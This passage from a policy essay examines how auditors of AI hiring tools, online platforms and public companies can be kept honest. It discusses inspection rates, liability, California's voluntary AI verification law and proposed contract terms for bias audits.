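Zornetta (2026), who studied how DSA auditors verified platforms' transparency reports, explains that these reports can guide policy only if somebody reliably checks them. Auditors' work needs checking too, and Sarbanes-Oxley created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to do this. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. In 2023 its staff found that in about 46% of the audits they examined, the auditors hadn't gathered enough evidence for some part of their opinion. The board mostly picks risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but 46% is striking after two decades of inspections.

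In the basic case of the earlier calculation, honesty pays for a bias auditor only if the chance of exposure is above 5%. If the city's 100 rechecks cover one audit in ten and catch half of the softened reports among them, the chance is exactly 5%, so the city would need slightly more than 100. If exposed, an auditor with only two other clients would lose $40,000 instead of $200,000, so at a 5% chance of exposure the city would need to add a fine of more than $160,000 to deter softening. If the city also assigned auditors at random, they would have almost nothing to gain from softening, and fewer rechecks would be enough.

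The rechecker should work from the vendor's original records and pick some audits at random and others because their results look odd, such as a run of ratios just above 0.8. California's registry has no routine rechecks. The state may investigate an auditor after someone reports misconduct, but job applicants rarely know enough to complain.

Some proposals for frontier AI would put government evaluators inside the companies. Taxpayers would pay them, the company couldn't replace them, and they would see more than a visiting auditor. The largest US banks have long had resident examiners, but when David Beim of Columbia University reviewed supervision at the New York Federal Reserve after the 2008 financial crisis, he found examiners too deferential to the banks. One person told Beim they had seen this happen within three weeks of starting the job. Rotating staff between companies would help,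 but few people have the skills to evaluate frontier AI, and the companies can pay them far more than a government can.

### Who is liable for a false opinion

A client can sue its auditor for breach of contract, but a client that wanted a flattering report won't. A job applicant misled by the report has little chance of winning a suit. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court refused to hold accountants liable for mere negligence to a lender who had relied on their work, because such claims could be limitless. Later cases allow some claims by outsiders who have a close relationship with the auditor, but a job applicant has no such relationship.

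Wider liability would make false opinions riskier for auditors, but they can respond by giving no opinion. Albert describes guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body for large audit firms, that auditors should often withhold a conclusion on duties the Commission is investigating. The group reasons that the Commission may hold evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks fear of liability also plays a part. In its audit of Facebook, EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions. Holznagel finds no basis in the DSA for these gaps, and they fall where an independent opinion would be most useful.

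Missing opinions can also make results look better. KPMG (2026), which audits platforms itself, reports that positive opinions rose from 72% to 79% between the two rounds and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. With the "positive with comments" category, the figures add up to 100% in both rounds, so they apparently leave out duties without an opinion. If auditors had judged 100 duties in the first round and then withheld their opinion on five of the 11 failures in the second, the negative share would have fallen to 6% and the positive share would have risen to 76%, even if no platform had improved. Some of the change may be real, but we can't tell how much from these percentages.

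Liability also affects the audited company. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) described SB 813 as a plan for companies to volunteer for certification in return for protection from some lawsuits. That would have made a lenient verifier very valuable to them. The final law omits the protection, so an audit is relevant but not conclusive in a lawsuit over harm. The law also keeps verification voluntary.

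Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from the advocacy group behind the idea, describes a competitive market of licensed verifiers working to outcomes set by government. Competition could lower prices, but verifiers would also compete for clients, so the model depends on a regulator willing to revoke licences. Other states have mostly moved cautiously:

- Virginia's April 2026 law, welcomed by Fathom (2026), only asks a commission to evaluate the model.
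- Connecticut's legislature passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom.
- A bill in the Minnesota Legislature would license verifiers, as would a federal bill, Representative Trahan's office's *The Frontier Act* (2026).

### The case against mandatory audits

Critics argue that mandates mostly produce paperwork. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) quotes the Business Software Alliance's objection that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. According to Citizen Portal, which summarises public hearings, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce warned that registering auditors before objective standards exist would create distrust. Audits under the DSA partly support the criticism about paperwork, since auditors wrote hundreds of repetitive pages and mostly checked whether platforms had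 documented their procedures.

The alternative is to rely on auditors' reputations and the threat of lawsuits. Arthur Andersen's collapse within a year of Enron's should deter other auditors, but Andersen already had strong reason to protect its name, since Enron's $52 million in fees was only about 0.6% of its $9.3 billion worldwide revenue. The people handling the account had much more to lose from upsetting Enron than the firm did. Reputation also works only when clients care about it. Albert notes that a UK regulator fined BDO £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence in unrelated work, and it's unclear whether the firm will lose any platform clients as a result.

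Voluntary assurance has worked well where the people relying on it pay for its mistakes. Fire insurers funded the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing body, because they paid when faulty wiring burned a building down. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have a similar interest in accurate bias audits of hiring tools. They could choose the auditor and charge employers more if their tools do badly. This might discipline auditors better than a city agency with few staff, if claims are common enough for insurers to care. Applicants rarely learn why a tool rejected them, so claims are probably too rare for now.

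### Terms for a bias audit contract

The retailer can adopt many of these reforms by contract, without new legislation. The terms below draw on the regimes above and the Northeastern University contract.

1. The auditor serves for three years and can't be reappointed. The retailer can end the contract early only for a breach, and must publish its reasons.
2. The fee is fixed. The retailer pays it in instalments on set dates, the last one before it sees the report.
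3. The auditor sells nothing else to the retailer or the vendor during the contract or for 12 months before and after. Nobody on the audit team takes a job with either in that time.
4. Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down which dates, jobs, groups and cut-offs it will use, and how it will treat duplicate applications, withdrawn candidates and tied scores. If it changes the plan, it reports the results both ways.
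5. The auditor gets every application since the last audit directly from the vendor's system. The retailer writes this duty into its software licence, because the audit contract can't bind the vendor.
6. The report gives the city's ratios, the ratios for each job at the cut-off the retailer really uses, and the selection rate of applicants whose sex or race is unknown. It shows the retailer's own records separately from any pooled data.
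7. The retailer has 30 days to point out factual errors and trade secrets but can't change the findings. The report marks anything removed and lists what the auditor couldn't examine.
8. The retailer publishes the summary on a date agreed in advance, whatever the results. If it doesn't, the auditor may. Neither the retailer nor the vendor uses the audit to advertise the tool as fair or free of bias.
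9. The auditor keeps its working papers for ten years, with applicants' names removed. In one of the three years, drawn by lot after the report is finished, a second firm repeats the calculation from the vendor's original records.
10. The confidentiality clause doesn't stop the auditor or its staff from answering a regulator or reporting suspected lawbreaking.
11. The auditor is liable for a negligent report up to ten times its annual fee and carries insurance for that amount. The contract lets rejected applicants enforce this term.

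The retailer's lawyers will probably strike the publication term first, because hiding a bad ratio in New York still costs less than publishing it. Auditors will resist liability to applicants, or charge more for it. A city government or a group of large employers could insist on both terms by refusing to license tools from vendors that won't cooperate. A small employer without that power should at least ask for the fixed payment dates, the written plan and direct access to the records, which add little to the price.
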